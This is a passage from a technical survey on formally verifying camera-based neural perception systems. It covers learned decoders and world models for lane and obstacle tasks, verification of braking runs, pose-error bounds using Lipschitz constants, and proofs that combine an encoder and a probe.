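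A few yes-or-no concepts have an exact shape because regulations specify it. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a detector for flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings, that compares the camera image with the images that the object's geometry can produce. They tested it on a 30-centimetre copy of runway markings, so a positive answer means only that the pattern is present, with or without a real runway.

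### A learned decoder in place of the equations

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a network to generate the camera images instead of writing camera equations. This network, a decoder, takes two numbers, a car's distance from a lane marker and its angle to it, and produces a 16 × 16 image. They trained it on 10,000 driving-simulator images, cropped and reduced to black and white. A verifier then treats the decoder and the perception network as a single network whose input is the two numbers, and tries to prove that the estimated distance is always within 25 centimetres of the true one.

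The verifier proved 218 of 400 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126, in about 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can put the simulated car in that position and check whether the network also fails on the simulator's own image.

The theorem covers only images the decoder produces. Serrano and colleagues call this correctness "modulo the learned decoder". If the decoder draws the lane marker slightly too far to the left, the perception network may be provably correct on that image but wrong on the real photograph. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the decoder's images scored 0.823 against the originals. That figure summarises the whole collection, so it doesn't limit the decoder's error at any particular position. The researchers also trained both networks on the same images, so the decoder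 won't reproduce conditions missing from them, and the proof doesn't cover how the perception network handles those conditions.

A learned decoder can include variation that nobody knows how to write down. In a second experiment, some lane markers had a gap of varying width, and the decoder learned an extra input z that controls the gap. With the tolerance doubled to 50 centimetres, the verifier proved 37 per cent of the cells for z between −0.1 and 0.1. But z is not in centimetres, so the result doesn't directly measure how much missing paint the network can tolerate.

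*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes such inputs, so each physical state produces exactly one image. This avoids spurious variation but leaves no way to represent the same street in different weather.

### The scale reached by 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the extra inputs but train the generator so that each one is a physical quantity, such as the lighting. A range of inputs then corresponds to a range of conditions an engineer can name. They verify a whole braking run rather than a single estimate. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network estimates the distance 20 times a second, and the car has to stop in time under every modelled condition.

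The state consists of the car's distance and speed, and is divided into 10,000 cells. The grayscale image generator comes from earlier work, whose verifier left 3,868 cells undecided.

| Image generator | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grayscale generator | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New colour generator | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

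All but three of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed. A cell counts as a failure if even one start within it leads to a collision, and some of those starts may be too close and too fast for any braking to prevent one.

The images are still 32 × 32 pixels, as in 2019, but verification now covers colour, changing conditions and up to 12 seconds of driving. More accurate perception networks also remain harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, but only 10 for an attention network with 1.73 million, whose distance errors were less than half as large. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

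Other researchers have extended the geometric approach. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into separate objects, bounds how each one moves in the image and recombines them, for simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) takes a three-dimensional scene learned from photographs and calculates how moving the camera changes the image, so that it can bound every image the camera could take over a range of positions.

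*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives pixel bounds for a camera moving in three dimensions without a learned generator. It uses them to test whether a network's answer stays the same under that movement, and finds systematic weaknesses in networks from a standard verification benchmark. The test needs a labelled starting image and the constant-concept premise, which is much safer here than for the altered digits because moving a camera slightly doesn't change which sign is in front of it.

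The largest state spaces have six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its angles. Santa Cruz and colleagues reach six by giving up the separate proof for each cell. They run their network on a grid of 1.58 million camera poses, 50 millimetres and 5° apart, and find a largest position error of 375.4 millimetres. They then add an allowance for the poses between grid points:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

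Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the camera model and the network, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. With δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.1651, the bound is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 millimetres.

The value of L₁ is questionable. The images are black and white, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump. A sound argument would instead bound the number of pixels that can change between a pose and its nearest grid point. If that number were 10,000, the image would change by √10,000 = 100, and the network's output by at most 16.5 millimetres instead of the 8.3 in the formula. This correction would change the total only slightly. The value of δ is also an estimate, based on finding no two identical images on the grid.

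A bound of 43 centimetres is poor for a sign that is at most 1.5 metres away. One standard geometric method had a median error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57.3 millimetres for the network. But that method produced no usable estimate for 16 per cent of the test images, and some of its estimates of the camera's angle were off by more than 60°.

If the camera equations are known, the estimating network may not be needed. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, divide the six-dimensional pose space into boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the target could cover from each one. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that could not have produced it and narrows down the rest. The remaining set of poses must include the true one if the camera model holds. The set included the true pose for all 138 real images of a road sign, taken with an event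 camera, which records changes in brightness. On average, it filled 5.5 per cent of the pose space, or 1.2 per cent after the researchers removed noise from the images. A single miss would have refuted the camera model, so these trials also test it. The method assumes that the target is clearly visible, and Ladner and colleagues warn that bad weather or deliberate tampering could violate that assumption.

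### Proving an encoder and a probe together

Developers can apply Yang and Rinard's method to a probe by treating the encoder and the probe as a single network that takes an image and outputs an answer. For yes-or-no concepts, a cell counts as proved if the true answer is the same throughout the cell and the verifier shows that the network gives that answer for every image in the box.

Suppose the concept is "the obstacle is less than 20 metres away". The true answer is 1 for cells entirely below 20 metres and 0 for cells entirely above. A cell that straddles 20 metres can't pass, however good the probe is. With cells half a metre wide, this leaves a strip of at most half a metre without a proof.

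Each proved cell supplies both premises that a latent certificate lacks. The model of the world shows that the concept holds throughout the cell, and the calculation through the camera model and the encoder shows that all the latents fall where the probe gives the matching answer. For instance, if the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 100, the two-number probe gives the same answer for every image less than 0.024 from the one whose latent is (3, 2). If the camera equations show that every image from a cell is within 0.02 of that image, the probe outputs 1 throughout the cell. Where the encoder has discarded a hazard, safe and unsafe cells share a latent and the verifier can't prove both, so the loss shows up as unproved cells.

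The size of the encoder is the main obstacle. If its known Lipschitz constant were a million instead of 100, the allowed image change would be 10,000 times smaller. The cells would have to shrink by about the same factor in each direction, so even a two-dimensional state space would need about 100 million times as many. Verifiers that calculate separate bounds for each cell do better than this, but the published proofs are still for small networks.

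For the pedestrian probe, a feasible first target might be a small encoder viewing a single test dummy of known shape in an empty yard. The proof could cover every position of the dummy within the camera's view, including positions that nobody photographed. It would hold only if the model of the yard's lighting is right. Developers would still need labelled photographs to test whether a probe that detects the dummy also detects a child in a raincoat.
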